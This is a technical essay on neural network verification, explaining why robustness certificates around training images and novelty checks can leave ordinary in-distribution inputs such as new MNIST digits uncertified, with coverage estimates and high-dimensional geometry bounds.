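# In-distribution inputs that no neural network certificate covers

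## Certificates, novelty checks and the inputs that fall between them

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove mathematical statements about a trained network's output. Its most common product is the local robustness certificate, a proof that a network gives the same answer for every input within a stated small distance of one known input. A novelty check runs while the system is in use and flags inputs that do not resemble the network's training data. An input can pass the novelty check and still lie outside every region that a certificate covers.

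Suppose developers train a network to read handwritten digits using MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, and then prove certificates around the training images. Someone then writes a clean, legible 1. The novelty check accepts the image because it resembles the 1s in the training set, and the network reads it correctly, but no certificate covers it. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows such a digit from the MNIST test set, whose images are not used in training. Changing the pixels of the closest training image by at most 0.2 each, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, can make the network misread that image as an 8. A certificate around the training image must therefore stop short of the misread version, and the test digit is much further away.

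### What a certificate proves

A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns to each input $x$ one label from a fixed list. In a neural classifier the last layer computes a score for every label, and $f(x)$ is the label with the highest score. The input itself is a list of numbers. An MNIST image is 28 pixels high and 28 wide, which makes 784 brightness values. Most verification work measures the distance between two inputs by the largest difference in any one of these numbers, the L-infinity distance. The L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ therefore holds every image that one can make from $x$ by shifting each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. In two dimensions the ball is a square with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. A network is locally robust at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

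$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon: \quad f(x') = f(x).$$

The formula covers infinitely many inputs near $x$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, warned that the property "does not necessarily carry over to other points that are not checked". They also defined a global version, under which nearby inputs anywhere in a large domain must receive similar scores. At the time, their software could prove the local version for networks with several hundred nodes, but the global version only for networks with a few dozen. Much of the difference comes from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Within a small ball, many ReLUs receive only positive or only negative values, so the software can treat them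 as linear functions. Over a large domain fewer of them do, so the software has more cases to examine.

A certified region is any set of inputs for which someone has proved a property of the network's output. The most familiar kind is a robust ball. A network's certified set is the union of its certified regions.

A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the format of the field's annual contest. Each verifier receives a network, a time limit and a property, such as local robustness for one MNIST image and one value of $\varepsilon$. It looks for a counterexample, which here is an image inside the ball that gets a different label. If it finds one, it returns it. If it can rule out every counterexample, the property holds. Otherwise it returns "unknown" or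 runs out of time.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample whenever the network is not robust, and incomplete if it does not always do so. With unlimited time, a complete verifier settles every query, but $n$ ReLU units, each on or off, can give up to $2^n$ cases. An incomplete verifier saves time by analysing a simplified outer approximation of the outputs the network could produce. If the whole approximation stays within one label, the proof is sound. If it extends into another label, the network may still be robust, but the verifier can only return "unknown", so the input stays uncertified even though no counterexample has been found.

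These proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, as Ladner and colleagues point out, but a working network rounds its numbers. The difference matters mostly for inputs very close to the point where the label changes, but it is not negligible. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark aimed at rounding errors on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

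### What a novelty check computes

Researchers usually call a novelty check an out-of-distribution detector. In the standard set-up, which *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) follows, the check computes a score for how foreign an input looks and compares it with a threshold. By a convention that *DAVIS* (2026) adopts, developers set the threshold so that the check accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, those from the same source as the training and test sets. One in twenty of these inputs therefore raises a false alarm by design. The opposite error, accepting a foreign input, depends on how well the score separates the two sources. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the best score in theory as the likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability density under the foreign source divided by its density under the training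 source. That ratio does not depend on where the certified regions are, so even an ideal novelty check tests where an input came from and does not search for counterexamples.

### Four combinations

Acceptance by the check and membership of the certified set are separate matters, so an input can combine them in four ways.

| | In the certified set | Outside the certified set |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | A new 1 that differs from a training 1 only by faint scanner noise | A clean new 1 in a different handwriting |
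| **Flagged** | A training 1 with an artificial speckle pattern, still inside its certified ball | A photograph of a shoe |

The noisy 1 is the case designers have in mind, and the shoe at least triggers a warning. The speckled 1 is odder because it is certified but never occurs in practice. A ball around a digit contains endless versions of that digit with arbitrary tiny changes to every pixel, and hardly any of them could come from a pen and a scanner. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) likewise notes that the small perturbations attackers use produce images that are not regular images from the data source. An ideal novelty check would flag such images, but a real one may well accept them because they are so close to genuine digits.

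The problem is starker for language. A network that classifies sentences first turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and the verifier certifies balls in the space of these vectors. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, report that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in the verified regions correspond to any valid sentence. Enlarging such a region can therefore add many certified vectors without covering any more sentences.

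A flagged input can also lie far from all the data and still have a stable prediction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks almost always give confident answers far from the data. High confidence doesn't prove that a prediction is stable, but a verifier could quite possibly certify that a digit network classifies the shoe, and every input near it, as an 8.

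The remaining case is the clean new 1, which the novelty check accepts but no certificate covers. Neither safeguard gives the operator a reason to hesitate. The network may be right about this digit and robust around it, but there is no proof. Wing (2020) argues in *Trustworthy AI* that any proof about a learned model has to state which data it covers, and distinguishes the data at hand from the unseen data on which the model must work. Certificates around training images cover neighbourhoods of the data at hand, and in the experiments of Geng and colleagues such neighbourhoods contained 0% of the MNIST test images. The operator could run the verifier on the new digit itself, but that can fail too. At one small radius, Le and Cao certified on average about 54 of 100 test digits for ten networks that were each about 99.5% accurate.

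### A worked example in the unit square

The gap is easy to calculate in two dimensions. Suppose inputs are distributed uniformly over a square with sides of length 1, and a verifier has proved local robustness with radius 0.01 around 100 known points. This gives 100 certified squares of side 0.02. If none overlap, they cover $100 \times 0.02^2 = 0.04$, or 4%, of the unit square. A perfect novelty check accepts every point in the unit square and flags every point outside it, so 96% of the inputs it accepts have no certificate. Full coverage would take at least 2,500 certified squares, laid edge to edge.

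A less perfect check only slightly lowers the share of new inputs that are accepted but uncertified. If the check follows the 95% convention and its false alarms are spread evenly over the square, that share is $0.95 \times 0.96$, or 91.2%.

Coverage by volume is the fraction of the input space that lies in the certified set, while coverage by probability is the chance that a new in-distribution input lies in that set. In this example both equal 4%, but only because the data are uniform. If half of all inputs fell inside the 100 squares, coverage by probability would be 50%, while coverage by volume would still be 4%. If the data lay along a thin curve that missed every square, coverage by probability would be zero. Coverage by probability is what matters to anyone who relies on the system, and a large certified volume does not guarantee that it is high.

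### Stability and correctness

A local robustness certificate establishes that a network's prediction does not change within a region, but not that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong at $x$, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label everywhere, so its certified set is the entire input space. A digit reader that always answered 1 would be such a classifier, and it would be right on 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. *Position* also points out that an input an attacker has already altered can have its own certificate.

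If the network classifies a labelled point correctly and a certificate covers the ball around it, then every prediction in the ball is correct, provided that the true label is also constant there. The verifier does not check this condition because it has no access to true labels. In the earlier unit square example, suppose the true label is "left" where the horizontal coordinate is below 0.5 and "right" elsewhere. A certified square centred at 0.495 runs from 0.485 to 0.505, and the network correctly predicts "left" at the centre and makes the same prediction throughout. The certificate is valid, but the predictions in a quarter of the square are wrong. Some definitions of adversarial changes account for this. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), for example, counts a change to an input as adversarial only if the true label stays the same.

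There is some evidence that the proviso holds for real images when the radius is small. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier robust at a point if its prediction is constant in the ball, and astute if that prediction is also the true label. They found that the closest two MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart. Experiments on robustness typically use a radius of 0.1, so a ball of that size around a training digit contains no training image of any other digit. However, this measurement covers only images in the dataset, and a ball contains many that are not.

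In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small alterations that change an image's true label. They altered MNIST test digits by at most 0.3 per pixel, far less than the separation of 0.737 between classes, and people read the result as a different digit in 21% of cases. When they made the alterations by hand with a limit of 0.4, the rate was 88%. They then tested a network with valid certificates of radius 0.4 for 87% of the test set. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its answers matched the human readings 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but the true label had changed inside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite supply of MNIST-style digits might not include these deliberately constructed images, so the result is more worrying for systems under attack than for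 ordinary new digits. It does show that wide gaps between the classes in a dataset cannot establish that the true label stays the same throughout a certified ball.

With text, an ordinary input may be enough to make a certificate guarantee the wrong answer. Casadio and colleagues imagine a certified region of sentences that ask a chatbot whether it is human. A language model asked to rephrase one of these questions wrote "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If that sentence's vector falls inside the region, the certificate guarantees that the network will classify it as asking whether the chatbot is human.

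The field usually reports certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a proved robust ball of a fixed radius around them. This figure measures correctness at the centre of each ball, against a label that a person supplied, and stability everywhere else in the ball. An input that arrives while the system is running has no such label. A verifier can still prove that the prediction for it is stable, but according to Brau and colleagues, no current method comes close to certifying that the prediction is correct.

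## How much of the data certified regions contain

Researchers calculate certified accuracy by trying to certify a ball around each test input. Brau and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and stably, whether or not anyone can prove it. Developers who certify balls around the training data before deployment need to know how often a new input lands inside a ball they have already certified, which certified accuracy does not measure.

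### Volume and probability

Let the input space have total volume 1, and let $C$ be the certified set. Coverage by volume is then $\mu(C)$, the volume of $C$. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of new in-distribution inputs, scaled so that a uniform distribution has $p(x) = 1$ everywhere, then coverage by probability is

$$P(C) = \int_C p(x)\, d\mu(x).$$

Suppose a network's only input is a sensor reading between 0 and 1, and 90% of readings fall below 0.1. If developers certify the interval from 0 to 0.1, coverage is 10% by volume and 90% by probability. Certifying the interval from 0.1 to 1 instead would raise coverage by volume to 90% but reduce coverage by probability to 10%.

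The two measures are linked through the peak density $p_{\max}$, the highest value that $p(x)$ takes anywhere. Let $U$ be the uncertified part of the input space. Replacing $p(x)$ with $p_{\max}$ throughout $U$ can only make the integral larger, so

$$P(U) = \int_U p(x)\, d\mu(x) \;\le\; p_{\max}\, \mu(U).$$

The chance that an input falls in the uncertified part is therefore at most the peak density times the uncertified volume. In the sensor example, the peak density is $0.9 / 0.1 = 9$. If the interval from 0.1 to 1 is certified, the bound is $9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, which equals the true chance. Certifying the interval from 0 to 0.1 instead gives a bound of $9 \times 0.9 = 8.1$, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The true chance in that case is 10%.

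Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) prove this inequality as Proposition 2 of *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*. They certify part of a robot controller's input space and leave the rest to a fallback, a trusted component that can replace an unsafe action. Their density describes how often the robot meets each input during a run of fixed length, so it changes whenever the controller does. They conclude that developers should enlarge the certified volume to give the fallback fewer opportunities to interfere. But they point out that volume alone does not determine how often the fallback intervenes, since one of their robots had less certified volume than another and needed fewer interventions.

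The inequality is most useful when the input has few dimensions and the data are fairly evenly spread. To guarantee that at most 1% of inputs are uncertified, developers must reduce the uncertified volume to $0.01 / p_{\max}$. For the sensor this is about 0.11% of the interval, which may be achievable, but for images it is too small to achieve. Suppose, generously, that all digit images lay in a box covering half the brightness range of each of the 784 pixels. That box would have a volume of $2^{-784}$, or about $10^{-236}$, so the peak density would be at least $10^{236}$. A certified set could then fill all but $10^{-230}$ of the input space and still miss every digit. If the data lie on a surface with no volume, they have no finite density and the inequality does not apply.

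Conversely, regions with very little volume can contain much of the data. Casadio and colleagues proposed regions for certification around sentences in a 30-dimensional space. One set of these regions filled less than one part in $10^{22}$ of the box enclosing the training data, yet contained 48% of a collection of newly generated sentences. For high-dimensional inputs, certified volume is therefore a poor guide to the probability that an in-distribution input is covered.

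### Regions proved and points contained

Casadio and colleagues separate two questions that a single success rate can blur: how many of the chosen regions a verifier can prove, and how many new points those regions contain. Suppose developers choose regions $S_1, \dots, S_l$ and assign each a class $c_i$. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the verifier proves that the network gives class $c_i$ to every point of $S_i$, and 0 otherwise. Verifiability is the share of regions proved,

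$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} v_i.$$

Generalisability is the share of a finite set $T$ of new points that lie in at least one region,

$$\frac{|T \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)|}{|T|}.$$

Verifiability can be 100% while generalisability is zero. A ReLU network's scores change continuously with its input, so if one label has strictly the highest score at a training point, it keeps the highest score throughout some small ball around that point. Since there are finitely many training points, one small enough radius works for all of them, and a complete verifier with enough time will verify every ball. But if the radius is also smaller than the distance from any training point to any new point, no ball contains a new point. Because developers can reach perfect verifiability by shrinking the regions, Casadio and colleagues want generalisability reported beside it.

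Generalisability depends on neither the network nor the verifier. It is an upper limit on coverage of $T$, because the certified set contains only the candidate regions that the verifier has proved. If no new point lies in any candidate region, coverage is zero however good the verifier is.

High values of both measures do not guarantee good coverage, however. Suppose a verifier proves nine regions out of ten, and half of the new points lie in some region. Multiplying the two figures suggests 45% coverage, but the true figure could be anything from zero to 50%. It is zero if every contained point lies in the one region that the verifier could not prove. This is a realistic worry, since large regions tend to contain more points and also to be harder to prove. The safe calculation counts only the points in proved regions:

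$$\hat{c} = \frac{|T \cap \bigcup_{i:\, v_i = 1} S_i|}{|T|}.$$

The choice of $T$ also matters. Casadio and colleagues made their new sentences by altering sentences from the dataset, for example by swapping two letters or repeating a word, so their figure measures how well the regions capture variants of known sentences. Estimating coverage by probability requires $T$ to be a fresh sample of the inputs that the system will receive.

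### Distances between MNIST images

Geng and colleagues calculated the L-infinity distance between every pair of MNIST images with the same label. In each of the ten classes, even the smallest distance was well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 edition of the annual verification contest (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*). A ball of radius 0.05 around any MNIST image therefore contains no other MNIST image of the same digit. This holds even for the 1s, which resemble one another more than other digits do when distance is measured across all pixels together.

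The measurement does not cover pairs of images with different labels. A test image of one digit is very unlikely to fall within 0.05 of a training image of another, because Yang and colleagues found that training images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart.

The figure of 0% for test images inside balls around training images follows from these distances. Geng and colleagues did not need to certify every training image to obtain it, because no ball of radius 0.05 around a training image contains a test image, whether or not the ball is certified. For radii up to 0.05, the figure is therefore 0% for any network, including a perfectly robust one.

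The finding is less certain for larger radii. The two MNIST networks came from the 2021 contest and had four and six layers of 256 neurons. For seven of the contest's MNIST instances, a counterexample was already known within the radius tested. The network can also misread the training image of a 1 as an 8, and within 0.2 of that image Geng and colleagues found versions that it misread as two other digits. These networks therefore have little room for large certified balls around at least some images.

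Networks trained specifically for robustness are another matter. The one that Tramèr and colleagues tested had valid certificates of radius 0.4 for most MNIST test images. A smallest distance above 0.05 does not rule out pairs of digits within 0.4 of each other, so the 0% figure should not be carried over to such a network. A direct test would find the largest provable radius $r_i$ around each training image $x_i$, and then check for each test image $t$ whether

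$$\|t - x_i\|_\infty \le r_i \quad \text{for at least one } i.$$

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured the certified radius of each image for 12 MNIST classifiers. Their method runs verification queries at several radii at once and cancels those made unnecessary by an earlier answer. A proof at radius 0.02 also holds at every smaller radius, and a counterexample at 0.04 rules out a proof at any larger one. For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are much larger. This variation isn't visible when every image is tested at the same radius, as in a verification contest. The few unusually large balls are the most likely to contain other in-distribution inputs.

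Bosman and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the radii for training images and those for test images. The comparison covered only correctly classified images and may have missed a real difference, but it suggests that the networks are about as stable around a new digit as around one from the training set. The new digit lacks a certificate because the existing balls are centred elsewhere, and the network is probably no more fragile there.

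The experiments also included CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. In most experiments, training networks to resist attacks significantly increased the radii, so such training could raise coverage. But for some of the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks, complete verification required too much computation to measure the radii precisely.

### Radii in a later contest and a different kind of input

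The radii in newer contest problems remain small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one benchmark that uses CIFAR-10 with a radius of 1/255, or about 0.004. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A new photograph falls inside the ball only if every value differs from the original's by at most 1, which in practice means it must be a near-identical copy of the same picture.

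A traffic-sign benchmark in the same contest uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, without stating a unit. If these are steps on a 0 to 255 scale, the largest is about 0.059 on a 0 to 1 scale. Another benchmark tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. The movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so a robot would have to return almost exactly to a known position for the certificate to apply.

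Contest designers choose problems that are difficult for verifiers but solvable, so these radii do not mark the limit of what anyone can prove. For the same reason, contest scores are poor evidence about ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 benchmark excluded images for which a standard attack found a counterexample and images that a fast method could already certify. In the main track of the 2025 contest, the winning verifier proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,082. These totals measure how well the software handles the selected problems, not whether new data fall inside the proved regions.

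One benchmark set of control problems requires a proof over the entire state space, which has between two and six dimensions. Its designers say most existing benchmarks check only a small neighbourhood of each data point or part of the state space. Full coverage is at least a sensible target when the input has so few dimensions.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures the coverage of certified regions in another low-dimensional system, ACAS Xu. This is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose networks take five inputs and choose among five pieces of advice, such as a weak left turn. With the type of encounter and the previous advice fixed, certified boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region of remaining inputs for which a weak left turn was the correct advice. Filling that region would take about 71 boxes of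 the same average size, even if they fitted together perfectly.

That number is manageable, but the same approach would require an unmanageable number for images. The 4.23% figure measures coverage by volume, and only within one kind of advice. Coverage by probability would also depend on how often aircraft encounter each situation.

### Estimating coverage from a sample

Developers can estimate coverage by probability without knowing the density. They fix the certified set, collect $n$ inputs that they did not use to choose it, and count the $k$ inputs that fall inside. The estimate is $k/n$. In the study of MNIST activation patterns, for example, 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 fell in a certified region defined by which neurons are on and which are off. This gives the 84% in Geng and colleagues' abstract, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 87%.

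If no input falls inside, the estimate is zero, but the true coverage may be slightly higher. When coverage is $c$, the chance that $n$ independent inputs all miss the certified set is $(1-c)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $c$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-c)^n = 0.05, \qquad c = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Suppose that none of the 10,000 MNIST test images lies in a ball of radius 0.05 around a training image, and that the test images are independent draws from the same source as new digits. Then, with 95% confidence, such balls cover less than 0.03% of new digits. If a novelty check accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, at least 94.97% of new digits would be accepted but uncertified.

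If every sampled input falls inside the certified set, 299 inputs are enough to show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%. Showing that coverage is at least 99.99% takes 29,956 inputs, all inside the set, and that many may be hard to collect where data are scarce.

Developers can save a lot of computing time by calculating distances before running the verifier. Checking whether an input lies in a ball takes only a distance calculation, whereas certifying the ball may take minutes or hours. Only balls that contain at least one sampled input can change $k$, so developers need to run the verifier only on those. If no ball contains a sampled input, as with the MNIST balls of radius 0.05, the verifier need not run.

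Developers who try ten designs and report the best one have to allow for ten chances of a lucky result. A simple correction divides the 5% error rate by ten, which raises the bound for zero hits in 10,000 inputs from 0.03% to about 0.053%. Repeated or closely related inputs also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If one person wrote a hundred of the digits, those images are not a hundred independent draws. The problem is worse for a robot, because its sensor readings barely change from one moment to the next, and 10,000 readings from a single run may amount to little more than one observation. In that case developers should sample separate runs and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between them.

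## Why small regions around known points miss new ones

In the unit square of the earlier example, 100 certified squares of side 0.02 covered 4% of the inputs. If each input consists of ten numbers instead of two, the input space is a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the certified regions are small ten-dimensional cubes. Together, 100 of them fill

$$100 \times 0.02^{10} \approx 10^{-15}$$

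of the space. Filling all of it would take $50^{10}$ small cubes, or about $10^{17}$, whereas 2,500 were enough in the square. In the 784 dimensions of MNIST, balls of radius 0.05 around all 60,000 training images fill less than $10^{-779}$ of the space.

These figures overstate the problem, because real inputs also occupy very little of the space. Pope, Zhu and colleagues point out in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) that randomly chosen pixels hardly ever form a meaningful image. Many researchers assume the manifold hypothesis, which holds that data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a standard example, a set of 698 pictures of one sculpted face. Each picture has 4,096 pixels, but only the lighting and two coordinates of the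 camera's position vary, so the pictures should lie on a three-dimensional surface.

Let $k$ be the dimension of the surface and $d$ the dimension of the space around it. Clean inputs lie on the surface, so their coverage depends on how much of the surface the balls contain. Inputs altered by noise or by an attacker lie slightly off the surface, and covering them is much harder.

### Covering the surface

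Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, count the balls for a flat $k$-dimensional patch with sides of equal length. They use straight-line distance, so their balls are round, unlike the box-shaped L-infinity balls of most verification work. They place the centres on a regular grid. The points furthest from any centre are the middles of the grid cells, at a distance of $\sqrt{k}/2$ times the grid spacing. Setting this distance equal to the radius gives the widest spacing that leaves no gaps, and the number of balls is then

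$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{k} \times \text{side}}{2 \times \text{radius}}\right)^k.$$

For a patch with sides of length 1 and balls of radius 0.1, this comes to 50 balls when $k = 2$, about 650 when $k = 3$, and $(\sqrt{10}/0.2)^{10}$, or about $10^{12}$, when $k = 10$. Halving the radius multiplies the count by $2^k$, which is 1,024 when $k = 10$.

Some arrangements need fewer balls than a grid, but any arrangement needs at least 3.9 billion to cover the ten-dimensional patch, because a ball of radius 0.1 contains at most $2.55 \times 10^{-10}$ of the patch's volume. Balls around 60,000 training points, the number in MNIST's training set, would cover at most 0.0015% of it. If new inputs were spread evenly over the patch, the probability that one is covered would also be at most 0.0015%.

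Box-shaped balls fit together without overlapping if the patch lines up with the pixel axes, so fewer are needed: $5^{10}$, or about 10 million. Real surfaces are curved, and moving along them changes many pixels at once, so neither count applies to them exactly. In both calculations, though, the count grows exponentially with $k$ and does not depend on $d$, so adding pixels does not make the surface harder to cover unless the extra pixels also add new ways for images to vary.

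### Filling the space around the surface

Suppose an attacker can move a clean input by up to $\varepsilon$ in any direction. The attacker can then reach every point within $\varepsilon$ of the surface $\mathcal{M}$. These points form a thickened surface, or tube, written $\mathcal{M}^\varepsilon$. Let $X$ be a finite set of $|X|$ known points on the surface, and let $X^\varepsilon$ be the union of the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them. Theorem 5 of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell limits the share of the tube that the balls can fill:

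$$\frac{\text{volume of } X^\varepsilon}{\text{volume of } \mathcal{M}^\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon^k}{\operatorname{vol}_k \mathcal{M}} \cdot |X|.$$

Here $V_n$ is the volume of an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1, and $\operatorname{vol}_k \mathcal{M}$ is the surface's $k$-dimensional volume, such as the area of a two-dimensional surface. When $n$ is even, $V_n = \pi^{n/2}/(n/2)!$, and the gamma function extends this formula to odd $n$. The theorem also requires $\varepsilon$ to be no larger than the distance from the surface to its medial axis, the set of points with more than one nearest point on the surface. This prevents different parts of the tube from overlapping.

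The proof compares two volumes. A $d$-dimensional ball of radius $\varepsilon$ has volume $V_d\,\varepsilon^d$. The balls fill the most space when none overlap, so their total volume is at most $|X|\,V_d\,\varepsilon^d$.

For the tube, the proof needs a lower bound. At each point of the surface there are $d-k$ directions perpendicular to it, and the tube extends a distance $\varepsilon$ in all of them. Each point therefore contributes a ball of dimension $d-k$, and adding these up over the surface gives

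$$\text{volume of } \mathcal{M}^\varepsilon \;\ge\; V_{d-k}\,\varepsilon^{d-k}\,\operatorname{vol}_k \mathcal{M}.$$

Dividing the first bound by the second gives the formula in the theorem. The lower bound holds for a flat patch, because its tube also extends past its edges. Some curved surfaces have slightly thinner tubes, so the following example uses a flat one.

Take $d = 784$, as for MNIST, and $k = 10$. The first factor in the theorem is

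$$\frac{V_{784}}{V_{774}} = \frac{\pi^5}{388 \times 389 \times 390 \times 391 \times 392} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-11}.$$

With sides of length 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second factor is $10^{-10}$. If $X$ is the earlier grid of roughly $10^{12}$ points, whose balls contain every point of the patch, the product of the three factors is about $3.3 \times 10^{-9}$. So the balls that cover all the clean inputs fill at most about three billionths of the tube.

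Using smaller balls on a finer grid doesn't help, because the radius and the side length cancel out. By the same comparison of volumes, filling the tube would take at least $3 \times 10^{20}$ balls of radius 0.1.

Small regions around known points miss new ones because almost all of a high-dimensional tube lies next to its outer edge. In this example, half of the tube's volume is more than 99.9% of the way from the surface to the edge. A ball centred on the surface can contain such a point only if the ball's centre is within about 0.004 of the spot directly beneath the point. Clean inputs are much easier to reach because they lie on the surface, and a ball contains every surface point within 0.1 of its centre.

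Theorem 5 therefore does not show that clean inputs are uncovered. It also has little bearing on ordinary noise, which need not push inputs to the edge of the tube. Suppose noise moves each new input 0.05 away from the patch, half the radius of the balls. A ball then reaches about 87% as far sideways as it does on the patch, and covering all of these inputs takes about four times as many grid points. The theorem matters most when an attacker can choose any point in the tube.

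A network can be right in the rest of the tube even when the covered volume is small. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, tested this with two parallel planes, one for each class. They trained networks to resist attacks within balls around grid points, spaced so that the balls just covered the planes. Their score is the average accuracy under attack over a range of attack sizes, out of a maximum of 1. The networks scored 0.94 when the space had ten more dimensions than the planes, and 0.87 when it had 500 more. By the volume bound, the balls filled at most about 26% of the tube in the first case and 0.6% in the second. Robustness fell much less than covered volume, so the networks must often have been right outside the balls. However, these scores come from attacks that failed, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

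### How far the balls could grow

Larger balls would cover more of the surface, but a ball that reaches another class no longer has a single correct label. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between classes in four image datasets, and the 0.737 given earlier for MNIST is one of their results. All distances are L-infinity distances on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses some of the classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

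| Dataset | Closest training images with different labels | Half that distance | Usual radius in attack experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in the last two datasets. They also found that test images are at least as far from training images of other classes, with minimum distances of 0.812 for MNIST and 0.220 for CIFAR-10.

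Half the distance is the natural limit if every ball has the same radius, since larger balls from two classes could overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can reach this limit in principle. If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, the classifier can give each input the label of the nearest class. An input within $r$ of its own class is then at least $r$ from every other, so the classifier is correct throughout a ball of radius $r$ around every data point. But the proof assumes this separation for every input the data source can produce, and new images from different classes could be closer together than those in the datasets.

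Verifiers often work with radii much smaller than the limit of 0.106. The 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues describe still uses the CIFAR-10 radius of 1/255 for its vision transformers, which is about one twenty-seventh of that limit. Even at that radius, the designers had to simplify the networks, which classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Contest radii are not the largest that anyone can prove. On a ten-dimensional surface, though, a 27-fold increase in radius would reduce the number of balls needed by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{14}$.

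Certified radii on MNIST have less room to grow. The network that Tramèr and colleagues tested has certificates of radius 0.4, which already exceed the limit of 0.369. This is possible because most digits are farther from other classes than the two closest digits of different classes are from each other.

Whether balls of the largest safe radius would contain new inputs depends on how far each new input is from the nearest known input of its own class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) proposes measuring distances within each class as well as the separation between classes. For MNIST, Geng and colleagues found that even the closest images of the same digit are more than 0.05 apart.

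In high dimensions, a point can be further from the nearest known point of its own class than from the other class. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one for each class. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer has radius 1.3, so every point on the inner sphere is 0.3 from the other class. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. Any ball around one of these points large enough to contain another would also contain points from the outer sphere, so even a perfect classifier would not give the whole ball one label.

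Their trained network had even smaller robust balls. It made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors on the inner sphere at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points there. The robust balls around those points therefore have a mean radius of at most 0.18, about a seventh of the distance between the closest two of the 10,000 points. However, these spheres have 499 dimensions, and real data may have far fewer.

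### Whether real data have few enough dimensions

If the surface has only a few dimensions, developers might cover it by collecting more data. This most promising objection to the covering argument depends on $k$, which researchers call the intrinsic dimension of the data.

Most estimates of $k$ start from the distances between neighbouring points. On a $k$-dimensional surface, the number of points within a small distance $r$ of a given point grows in proportion to $r^k$. Doubling $r$ includes four times as many points on a plane and eight times as many in a solid. Pope and colleagues used this relationship to estimate 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they counted. They checked the method on images of dogs that they made by varying ten inputs to an image generator, and the estimates were close to ten.

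*Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) tests dense sampling more directly by measuring how the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour shrinks as a sample of $n$ images grows. On a $k$-dimensional surface this distance falls in proportion to $n^{-1/k}$, so halving it takes $2^k$ times as much data. The observed rates correspond to $k \approx 15$ for MNIST and $k \approx 35$ for CIFAR-10.

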